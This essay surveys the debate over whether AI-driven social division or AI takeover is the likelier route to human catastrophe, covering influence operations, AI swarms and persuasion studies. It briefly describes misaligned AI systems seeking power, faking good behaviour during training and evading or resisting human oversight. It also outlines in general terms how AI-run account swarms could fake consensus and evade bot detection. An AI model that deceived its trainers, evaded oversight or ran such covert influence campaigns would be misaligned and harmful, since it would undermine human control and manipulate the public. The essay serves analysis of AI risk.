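# AI-Driven Social Division and AI Takeover: Which Is the More Likely Path to Human Catastrophe?

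## The two routes and what counts as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, planning and persuading. Researchers, company leaders and politicians disagree about whether it could bring about a catastrophe for humanity, and about who would do the harm. Some expect AI-driven social division, in which people use AI to set groups against each other, within or between countries, until the hostility ends in mass violence or leaves societies unable to deal with their other dangers. Others expect an AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain control over humanity's future.

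*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilization must come from the humans who direct them. Their opponents mostly share the worry about human actors. The two camps disagree about whether human misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. Someone can therefore accept everything the first camp believes about propaganda and still think takeover is the larger threat.

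### Four meanings of AI-driven division

Social division means hostility and a loss of shared facts between groups, which makes cooperation harder and violence easier. It existed long before computers, so only the part that would not exist without AI counts as AI-driven. This part can arise in four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, is trying to divide people.

The plainest way AI can drive social division is as a weapon in influence operations, which are coordinated and disguised efforts to change what a population believes or does. Operators already use chatbots for this. In February 2026, the Axios article *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user tried to undermine support for Japan's prime minister. A few months later,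 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described people, probably in China, who posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write short comments and make images blaming data centers for household electricity bills. They posted these on X next to links to real news stories. Hardly anyone responded, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that tracks how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI depends on data centers and has a stake in how readers see their critics, but reporting that the operation had almost no effect does little to exaggerate the threat.

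Division can also be a by-product that nobody wants. A social media feed that ranks posts by how long they hold attention may favor those that make people angry, and an employer who replaces staff with software to cut costs may also add to division. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI would cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies softened its effect on jobs, according to Computer Weekly.

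People also fight over AI itself, including who pays for the data centers, whether to slow development down, and which country gets ahead. These conflicts can arise without any AI-generated content. The data center campaign belongs in both this category and the first, since its operators used AI to inflame a real American argument about AI.

Finally, an AI system with aims of its own might divide humans because divided opponents are easier to beat. The interviewer Andy Fitch asked the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about a version of this, in which an AI would not need to dominate people by force if it could manipulate them through weaknesses they do not recognize. Such a system's posts might look just like those of a propaganda office, but they would serve the system's own aims. This kind of division is therefore a method of takeover, and counting it under social division as well would count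 the same catastrophe twice.

The question is mainly about people using AI deliberately, because the claim at issue is that humans will use AI to turn societies against themselves. In a wider sense, AI-driven division also includes division that arises as a by-product of AI use and quarrels over AI itself. Estimates based on the wider sense will be higher whatever the evidence, so it matters which sense a forecaster uses.

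### What makes a takeover a takeover

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over humanity's future by their own action and against human wishes. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lays out the usual argument for expecting one in four steps:

1. Some AI systems become capable enough to pose a danger on this scale.
2. Some of those systems develop goals that conflict with human goals. Researchers call this misalignment: the system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.
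3. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in order to reach their goals.
4. Their power-seeking leaves humanity permanently without control.

The third step sounds the strangest, but an AI could seek power without hating people or wanting to rule them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains that power and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all have reason to collect them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a capable misaligned system could fake good behavior during training and gain power later, which would make the problem hard to notice in time.

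Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool to divide, attack or oppress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misuse from misalignment, noting that misuse can begin with a system that does exactly what its makers intended. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here an AI powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. A misaligned AGI may take over, while an aligned one gives the person or group it obeys more power than anyone has ever had.

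The two routes can lead to similar outcomes, so they have to be distinguished by who acts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. In both cases, a determined adversary quickly defeats an established order that cannot easily regain power, but humans carried out every part of the coup.

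"Loss of control" is a broader term than takeover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition that covers any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whether or not the systems are pursuing a goal. The literature also distinguishes active loss of control, where systems evade or resist human oversight, from passive loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as people handing over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. Only the active kind fits the definition of takeover, because people who delegate step by step are giving up authority by choice, at least until they want it back and can't regain it.

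### Three sizes of catastrophe

Arguments about which route is "more likely" often go wrong because the two sides have different disasters in mind. It helps to fix three sizes:

- A mass-casualty event kills at least one million people.
- A global catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a few years. At today's population that is over 800 million people.
- An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

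The gaps between these sizes are enormous. World War II killed about 75 million people, some 3 percent of the world's population at the time. That is many times the threshold for a mass-casualty event but nowhere near the second threshold. The third size differs in kind because it is defined by permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilization-scale catastrophe can still fall short of an existential one if humans survive, keep or can rebuild enough of their civilization, and still have a real say in their own future. Humanity could also permanently lose its influence over the future in a takeover that leaves people alive and even prosperous. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, though it would not meet either of the two smaller thresholds.

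Which route is more likely can depend on the size of the catastrophe, because the share of disasters that grow into larger ones may differ between the routes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a certain period division has a 5 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty event, one that kills a million people, and takeover has a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that 1 percent of the division disasters become existential, but half of the takeover disasters do. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent, through division and 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent, through takeover. Division is two and a half times as likely to cause a mass-casualty event, but takeover is twenty times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Two people who agree on all these figures could still disagree about which route is more likely to lead to catastrophe if they mean different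 sizes of disaster by the word.

Real estimates for war fall off steeply in this way. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022) put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35 percent, the chance of a war deadlier than World War II at about 10 percent, and the chance of an extinction-level war at between 0.1 and 1 percent. These are one person's best guesses, and poppinfresh warns that some of the probabilities in the underlying model could shift tenfold with more research. The steepness is easier to defend than the numbers, since an extinction-level war would have to be about thirty times as severe as World War II. Ord gives a physical reason as well in *The Precipice Revisited*. He knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out nuclear war with the arsenals of around 2020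 would lead to human extinction, though he expects those arsenals to grow.

Which size of catastrophe should matter most is a question of values. Maheshwari's *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* recounts a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents every generation that could have followed. A reader who agrees will care mainly about the existential ranking, while one who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to look at smaller catastrophes.

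### Is division a risk or a risk factor?

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, Ord separates existential risks from existential risk factors. An existential risk is a danger that could itself destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as an engineered pandemic. Risk factors, he told Fitch, "may not by themselves pose existential risks", but they raise the total. Ord measures a factor by how much the total would fall without it. His main example is war between great powers. He estimates that ruling it out for the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total for the century at about one in six, so a tenth of it is more than one and a half percentage points. A risk factor can therefore matter more than many of the dangers that could destroy humanity's potential directly.

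By this standard, social division is a risk factor, because hatred between two groups can end a civilization only by leading to something else, such as a war or a failure to stop a plague. Covid showed on a small scale how division can weaken the response to a plague. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger, and for a few months it partly did, but then the response split along existing national and political lines.

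It is unclear how much a divided world adds to the danger. poppinfresh argues that tension between great powers makes cooperation harder and speeds up the development of dangerous weapons, but that it may also speed up defensive technology, and that countries that do not copy each other's policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. The post leaves this pathway out of its model because its net effect is too uncertain. The benefit of not copying policies applies to rival governments, though, and it is hard to see what a country gains when its own citizens stop believing each other. Kasirzadeh (2024) raises a different difficulty in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that many smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe without one decisive event, which would blur the line between risk and risk factor.

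In smaller disasters, such as a civil war or a campaign of massacre that kills a million people, division can be the main cause rather than a background condition. Takeover, by contrast, is itself an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. Comparing division with takeover at the existential scale therefore means comparing a cause with an outcome. It is fairer to compare how likely each is to lead to the same outcome.

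The two routes also overlap. Hostile countries may race to build powerful AI and skimp on safety, and a misaligned system may take over as a result. That catastrophe counts as a takeover because AI systems perform the decisive act, and division is a risk factor for it. Someone deciding what to work on could still reasonably choose to reduce the hostility between countries.

### Over what period, and compared with what?

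A probability of catastrophe needs a time span. The 10 percent chance of a war deadlier than World War II covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which comes to about 1.3 percent per decade if the danger is the same every year. The danger from AI is unlikely to be that constant. Division needs no further technical progress, since the people OpenAI banned were using a commercial chatbot. Takeover needs systems that can defeat human resistance, and experts disagree about how soon those will exist. A short period therefore tends to make catastrophe through division more likely relative to takeover, unless such systems arrive quickly. Ten years is a useful span for the near term because it is long enough for AI to change a great deal and short enough that present evidence still has some bearing.

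The baseline risk without AI matters just as much. A takeover can't happen without AI, so its entire probability counts as risk from AI. But great powers fought each other long before AI existed, and most of the hatreds that could start the next war are old. AI-driven division therefore accounts only for the added risk, which is the probability of catastrophe with AI minus the probability without it.

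### Three hard cases

**A ruler uses obedient AI to crush all opposition.** This is misuse, however complete the ruler's power becomes, because the AI carries out a human's wishes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, while a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. The outcome would count as an existential catastrophe, one Ord calls "a world in chains", if the resulting regime ruled the world and could never fall.

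A tyrant could use AI to take power without social division. Division would be one of the causes if the ruler rose by setting groups against each other, but surveillance and force could also be enough in a united country. The case therefore supports the broad claim that "humans with AI are the real danger", but not the narrower claim that "AI-driven division is the real danger". It would become an AI takeover if the AI stopped obeying and kept the power for itself.

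An AI swarm consists of many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt toward one goal. Suppose an operator launches one to inflame ethnic hatred and then cannot stop it. This would be a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), because humans could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the system.

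*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. If platforms can simply delete the accounts, the swarm is a "deviation". If it does great damage and is contained only with great difficulty, it is a "bounded" loss of control. It falls far short of a "strict" loss of control, in which the harm is maximally severe and permanent. The swarm is still pursuing the goal its owner gave it and is not gaining control over humanity's future, so any deaths it causes count under division. It would count as takeover if it began to gather power for ends that no human had set.

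**A war begins because of a chatbot's error.** An intelligence officer asks a chatbot to summarize some reports, the summary contains a false claim about an enemy shipment, and commanders act on it. Something similar may have nearly happened: US forces reportedly came close to intercepting a Chinese ship because of a mistake in an AI-assisted report (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*). This is not a takeover, because the chatbot has no aim that the war would serve. Nobody used the chatbot to do harm, either.

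The war is an accident. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, classifies reliability failures as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use. It also describes the human contribution to such an accident, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

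Division can still contribute to the disaster. The false claim might lead a hostile government to send a boarding party where a friendly one might phone instead. But if the two countries were enemies before AI came along, their hostility is ordinary social division, and AI added only the mistake.

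## The argument that division is the nearer danger

In March 2023, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but speaks for himself, told The Guardian what he feared AI would lead to. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) reports his fear that people would "use our technology to become mutually unintelligible", lose the understanding and self-interest they need to survive, and "die through insanity, essentially". He thought it ridiculous to ask whether AI would take over the world.

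Lanier has described two ways people might die because they can't understand each other. The first is slow and starts with social media. He told UnHerd that the algorithms that choose what people see had made them a little more vain, paranoid and irritable, and that this was enough to alter politics. He thought newer AI could have the same effect more strongly, to the point that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction". The second is a sudden attack. In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he imagined someone in a hostile government on a war footing sending everybody convincing videos of their own relatives being tortured or abducted. He expected chaos even if people soon learned that the videos were fake.

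An enemy could use AI to divide people deliberately, but division could also develop slowly as a by-product of AI use. In Stover's account of the slow version, people who leave their thinking and writing to chatbots may eventually find it impossible to understand one another, even without propaganda.

Lanier did not say why this should happen before a takeover. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 post on the website fast.ai by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, offers a reason. They were answering a statement, signed by many leading AI scientists and executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They replied that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come earlier, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. They support this only with a remark about the history of technology,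 but there is a better argument. An AI acting alone needs to supply the aim, the plan and the means. A person using AI supplies some of these, so the AI can be less capable, and less capable systems arrive sooner.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that bad information could endanger the whole human species. In his view, human power comes from cooperation in large numbers, and information holds the cooperating networks together, so even wise and kind people tend to make bad decisions when they receive bad information. He fears that AI could create a "Silicon Curtain" that divides the world into rival blocs, as the Iron Curtain did in the Cold War. The race to build AI would also produce ever more destructive weapons, so a small incident could start an enormous war. He sees communication failing in daily life too, and complained to GZERO Media that despite the most sophisticated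 information technology in history, "people can no longer talk with each other".

Other writers hold that human misuse of AI is a greater danger than AI itself. The philosopher Michael Huemer takes this view in a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, as does the technology journalist Carl Franzen in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Franzen was responding to a wave of alarm in September 2026. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen thinks it much more likely that people will train AI systems and send them on destructive missions against other people.

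### The argument in four premises

The strongest parts of these positions fit together into a single argument:

1. People who want to divide societies already exist and have the tools to try.
2. AI makes division cheaper to produce or stronger in its effects.
3. Division can grow into catastrophe.
4. Takeover needs abilities or aims that AI systems lack for now.

The conclusion is that, in the near term, AI is more likely to lead to catastrophe through division than through takeover. The premises give a reason to expect this, and each can be checked separately. They don't strictly prove it, since a takeover could be unlikely and a catastrophe through division even less likely.

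In 2023, Lanier pointed to the fake accounts that Russia had created to sow division in the United States. He doubted that Russia had the computing power for very large AI models and worried more about China. He could imagine China exploiting TikTok data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan. People who run such accounts no longer need to build a model, since they can use ChatGPT.

Hardly anyone denies that such people exist, but it is less clear how much harm they want to do. A government that stirs up hatred in a rival country usually wants to weaken that country, and a catastrophe that reached its own cities would defeat the purpose. The argument therefore holds only if the harm goes further than the people causing it intend, or if a few of them don't care how far it goes. Harari's history suggests that this can happen without a population of fanatics. He observes that most Germans in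 1933 were not psychopaths, yet a great many of them voted for Hitler.

**Whether cheaper propaganda increases division.** Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane* reports Lanier's claim that AI can make fake news "faster, cheaper and on greater scales", and that this is where humanity might meet its extinction. But cheaper propaganda increases division only if a shortage of propaganda was limiting division. If the limit is instead how much people read or whom they trust, ten times as many posts may change very little. For example, the campaign against American data centers used a chatbot to write its comments and still found almost no audience.

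Some technologists reject the premise. Harari cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that information technology tends to improve nearly every part of life, including by spreading democracy and reducing violence. Harari responds by citing an 1858 magazine editorial which declared that old prejudices and hostilities could not survive the telegraph, but two world wars followed. This is a good reason to distrust the optimists' predictions, though it does not show that the telegraph made the wars more likely.

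Lanier partly agrees with the optimists. He told The Guardian that chatbots may be an improvement on social media feeds, because a chatbot gives a different answer each time and the user has to choose between them, whereas a feed selects content automatically. Whether AI has made societies more divided in practice has to be measured.

**From division to catastrophe.** This premise is true if hostility can cause mass death that would not otherwise have happened, for example through a war that a less hostile government would have avoided. Few people dispute it at the scale of a million deaths, because group hatred has led to mass killing many times. It faces serious objections at the existential scale, since Ord knows of no way that an all-out nuclear war with recent arsenals would cause extinction. Even some people who share the worry about human failings expect the resulting harm to fall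 short of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case that critics of the takeover story have made in the media, which includes the claim that serious but not existential harm is more likely than existential harm.

Another difficulty is that, by Harari's own theory, false beliefs can unite people as well as divide them. He argues that large networks often hold together through shared fictions, and that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were both deluded and very strong. The Axis powers came close to winning World War II in late 1941 and early 1942. A government that uses AI to convince all its citizens of the same lie weakens their grasp of the truth without dividing them, though it may make them more willing to fight neighboring countries. Lanier's word "insanity" covers both a society that can't agree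 on anything and one that agrees on a delusion. The first might not manage to organize against a plague, while the second might organize very well for a war.

In 2023, the argument that AI still lacked what it would need for a takeover was mostly about its abilities. An article in Fortune (2023) argued that AI could not make the layered judgments a takeover would require, and that it lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), added that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would still need people to supply its energy and chips, so they expected it to preserve humanity.

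Swoboda and colleagues reply that such a system would probably find ways to get resources without human help, such as making money on financial markets or manipulating people. In this reply, they assume that a superintelligence already exists and don't address how soon one will. A claim about what AI lacks "for now" depends on that timing.

Franzen relies much less on what AI can't do. His main reason is his belief that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Further progress in AI would undermine the claim about abilities, but not this one. Harari denies both claims. AI "isn't a tool – it's an agent", he writes, because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. Lanier thinks of AI as a tool, but he offers this as the most practical way to think about it, and concedes that nobody can be sure.

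### Killing one another and falling apart

People in this debate conflate two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The misuse claim is that humans will use AI to kill or oppress one another. The division claim is that AI-driven division will destroy societies' ability to survive.

A weapon of mass destruction built with AI would support the misuse claim even if division played no part. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system that chemists had designed to find medicines. In 2022 researchers showed that it could easily be repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. Swoboda and colleagues also warn that AI could help a small group, or even one person, make a biological weapon. Someone in a united and trusting society could still use such a weapon to kill a great many people.

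In the slow confusion Lanier describes, by contrast, nobody has to use AI to attack anyone. The harm comes from millions of people losing the ability to make sense of the world together. His example of the fake abduction videos fits both claims, because an enemy uses AI deliberately and the damage comes through panic and distrust.

The five positions divide as follows:

| Author | Main fear | Which claim | View of takeover |
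|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | People become too confused to act in their own interest | Division, with misuse as one possible cause | Rejects the picture of AI as a rival to humans |
| Lazar and colleagues | People use AI recklessly, or to gather power and wealth | Misuse | Possible, but less urgent |
| Harari | AI inflames conflict between rival powers | Division, mainly between countries | Fears it as well |
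| Huemer | People misuse AI | Misuse | The smaller danger |
| Franzen | People use AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another | Misuse | Much less likely |

Only Lanier comes close to defending the whole argument, and he gives no probabilities. In *Nexus*, Harari argues that division could end in catastrophe but does not rank it above takeover. In his second scenario, the Silicon Curtain separates all humans from their new AI overlords, and he writes that people who see China, Russia or the United States as the main source of a totalitarian nightmare misunderstand the danger. Citing the book as evidence that humans are the real threat leaves out this part of his argument.

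The other three support the division claim less than they first appear to. Lazar and colleagues list inequality, loss of freedom and the concentration of power among the harms to expect. Franzen warns of people using AI against other people, and says the Trump administration has supplied the clearest evidence of that danger. But a government can oppress its citizens without turning them against each other. If these authors are right, human misuse is a bigger danger than takeover, but division might still be a small part of that misuse.

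A loose definition also makes the misuse claim true automatically. Lazar and colleagues count people who use AI negligently as well as those who use it maliciously. If a company carelessly trains a misaligned system that then takes over, the catastrophe could count as the work of a rogue AI or of a negligent human. If the negligence is enough to make it a human catastrophe, then almost every takeover is one, and the claim that humans are the greater danger no longer conflicts with the fear of takeover.

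Swoboda and colleagues find the same problem in what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings would be enough and there is little need to study takeover. They reply that any harm from technology can be traced back to some human failing, which makes the claim true but uninformative. Learning which failings to correct would require studying how a takeover could happen. Comparing the two paths is informative only if each catastrophe is classified by who performs the decisive act, so the careless company's disaster counts as takeover.

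### From "already happening" to "more likely"

Many writers treat it as decisive that AI-driven division has begun in some form while takeover has not, but they usually conclude from this which risks to address first, not which are more likely to cause catastrophe. Lazar and colleagues call the other risks from AI "as important" and "much more urgent". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also recommends addressing more urgent harms first, especially because researchers have limited resources. Richards and colleagues worry that talk of extinction could distract from disinformation, manipulation and the military misuse of AI.

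Swoboda and colleagues tested this last worry and found little support for it. They note, for example, that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so they are not neutral. Even if talk of takeover did distract people from division, that would at most be a reason to talk about it less and would not make takeover less likely.

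The fact that AI-driven division is already happening is weak evidence that it is the more likely path to catastrophe. A catastrophe requires a series of steps, and a danger that has started has completed only the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attempts to divide societies over the next ten years are certain, that they have a 10 percent chance of making some country's divisions much worse, and that this has a 1 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty event. The overall probability is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of AI systems able and inclined to take over, and a 10 percent chance that they then cause a disaster of the same size. That probability is 0.5 percent, five times as high, even though the takeover danger may never begin.

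A record of past attempts can count against the argument. Influence operations were common before 2023, and nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to AI-made propaganda. Each operation that fails is weak evidence that such operations usually fail. Defenders can answer that the tools are improving, or that the damage builds up unseen, as Lanier's story about small increases in paranoia implies. Both answers are reasonable, but they rest on a forecast, so anyone who relies on them can't dismiss takeover simply because it is also a forecast.

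People also have time to learn how to respond to dangers that have already started. Lanier proposes that programs label the fake images and videos they create, and that digital information carry a record of where it came from. If one system of labels fails, people can try another. By contrast, Swoboda and colleagues point out that if a superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

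The defenders' best reply is that rogue humans get an earlier start and more attempts, because any improvement that brings AI closer to taking over also gives people better tools they can use at once. Over a fixed period, this can offset a higher yearly risk from takeover. Suppose division has the same small chance of causing a mass-casualty event in each of the next ten years, while takeover has twice that yearly chance, but only once sufficiently capable systems exist. If those systems arrive after five years, the two dangers are about equal over the decade. If they arrive later, division is more likely to cause such an event.

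This is a sound argument for calling division the nearer danger, but it depends on when those systems arrive. Lazar and colleagues believed in 2023 that most people who signed the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. According to Franzen, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Taking over the internet would not be the same as taking control of humanity's future. But if systems capable of taking that control arrive within a year or two of Amodei's date, division is only slightly nearer.

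The reply also works better for some harms than for others, because a head start only helps people cause harms that some of them want. Plenty of people would like to see a rival country torn apart by hatred, and a few would like to kill millions, but almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct or to lose control of its future to machines. A would-be world dictator might want everyone else to lose their freedom for good, but could achieve that without social division.

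## Whether AI makes societies more divided

The argument that division is the nearer danger holds only if AI makes division cheaper to produce or stronger in its effects. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, says that an information operation can now have "quality that was impossible in 2016 for super, super cheap". Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with its own reasons to portray American elections as chaotic, but the remark about cost is hardly controversial. It is much harder to find out whether cheap propaganda makes people more hostile, because researchers have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not.

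Researchers have made such a comparison for the best-known campaign from before generative AI. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that paid people to pose as Americans online, ran thousands of Twitter accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the election and worked out how many of the agency's posts could have reached each of them. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw the most posts. The researchers detected no link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

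A survey of that size can miss small effects, and this one covered a single platform. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the finding in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), but add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. They think relying on human labor limited the operation, because it was expensive and the staff could post only so often and were slow to learn what worked. AI could remove those limits, but that would not help much if the posts failed because they mostly reached people who already agreed with them.

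### From bots to swarms

A traditional bot network is a set of accounts that repeat the same message, often on a fixed schedule. The repetition makes a topic look popular, so the platform's ranking software shows it to more people. It also makes the network easier to detect, because hundreds of strangers rarely post nearly identical sentences in the same minute, and detection software looks for that pattern.

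AI swarms would be harder to spot because their accounts would not behave alike. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the accounts remember earlier exchanges, vary their tone and content, and adjust as people respond. The swarms also need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One account might spend months posing as a nurse who complains about night shifts before it mentions politics, while another poses as a retired soldier who uses different vocabulary and posts at different hours. An operator could give thousands of such accounts one goal, such as making voters doubt an election commission, and leave the wording to the software.

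With that many believable accounts, an operator could fake a consensus. People form opinions partly by noticing what others like them seem to think. A swarm could map a social network to find receptive communities, join them, and make the same claim in each community's style, with its accounts liking one another's posts. A reader who sees a veteran, a student and a churchgoer agree would normally count that as three pieces of evidence, but it is one at most if the same operator runs all three accounts. Faked agreement could also weaken a community's ability to correct its own mistakes, because the average of many people's guesses often beats an expert's guess, but only if people judge independently.

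The same tools could keep groups believing different facts about the same events. After a riot, AI-run accounts in one community could report that the police attacked first, while those in another reported that the protesters did. Each version would be written in its audience's language and appeal to its grievances, and real people would then pass it on. Eventually, the two groups would share too few facts to argue usefully.

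Separate realities divide people, but a fake consensus may not. If it appeals to people on both sides, it makes them agree on something false, as in Harari's examples of large societies held together by shared fictions. That agreement could still lead to violence if it was about a minority or a foreign enemy. Schroeder and colleagues are worried about harm to democracy, which both separate realities and fake consensus would cause, so not everything in their paper is a prediction of division.

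Catching a swarm might not undo its effects. Some operators may even welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake can start to distrust real users and accuse them of being bots. Swarms could also harass politicians, journalists and scholars with thousands of personalized insults, driving them out of public life before anyone realizes the anger was artificial.

The authors call these routes to harm "conditional claims", meaning that they may come true under some conditions, especially where platforms reward coordinated messages and do little to check who is posting. The paper mixes established facts with forecasts, so it helps to separate them:

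| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models can write persuasive text tailored to an audience | Shown in laboratory experiments |
| Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people, appear in election campaigns | Documented in 2024, in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States |
| Propaganda websites publish articles mainly for AI systems to absorb | Pro-Russian networks already appear to do this |
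| Swarms run millions of small tests and spread whichever messages work best | Projection |
| Swarms fake agreement across whole societies or keep groups in separate realities | Projection |
| Swarms erode trust until people accept emergency measures, such as postponed elections | Projection of an extreme case |

As of autumn 2026, the projections had not been confirmed. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI supplies translation and volume. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is some support for the claim that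 AI lowers the cost of propaganda, but it does not show whether readers became more hostile.

### Changing an opinion is not the same as raising hostility

Most experiments on AI and politics have measured persuasion. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some participants discussed a political position with a chatbot that argued for it, and others did not. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup raised agreement by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

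The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to information the model had about the individual added less than a percentage point. This last result weakens the case for some of the fears about swarms, which are based on the assumption that tailoring makes propaganda much more powerful. It doesn't rule them out, because a swarm would tailor its messages to whole communities and would work by making a view look popular, which can't be tested in a one-to-one conversation.

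*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments conducted before real elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The American effects were small, but larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

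In both studies, people knew they were taking part in research and agreed to spend several minutes reading arguments. Someone running a propaganda campaign can't count on that attention, as the failed campaign against American data centers showed, so the size of an effect in an experiment is little help in predicting a campaign's effect when nobody stops to read.

A deeper problem with using these results as evidence of division is that changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them dislike each other more. Political scientists distinguish disagreement over policy from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. The two can change separately, and people who agree about taxes can still hate each other. When a chatbot talks a Trump voter into a slightly better opinion of Harris, it brings the two camps closer together. The camps might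 instead move further apart if each camp's chatbots spoke only to its own members.

Persuasion can create hostility when it concerns another group. Someone who comes to believe that immigrants are poisoning the water supply also gains a reason to hate them. The chatbots in these two studies argued for policies and candidates, so the results don't show how easily AI could persuade people to hate another group. Testing that ethically would be hard.

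#### Experiments on social media feeds

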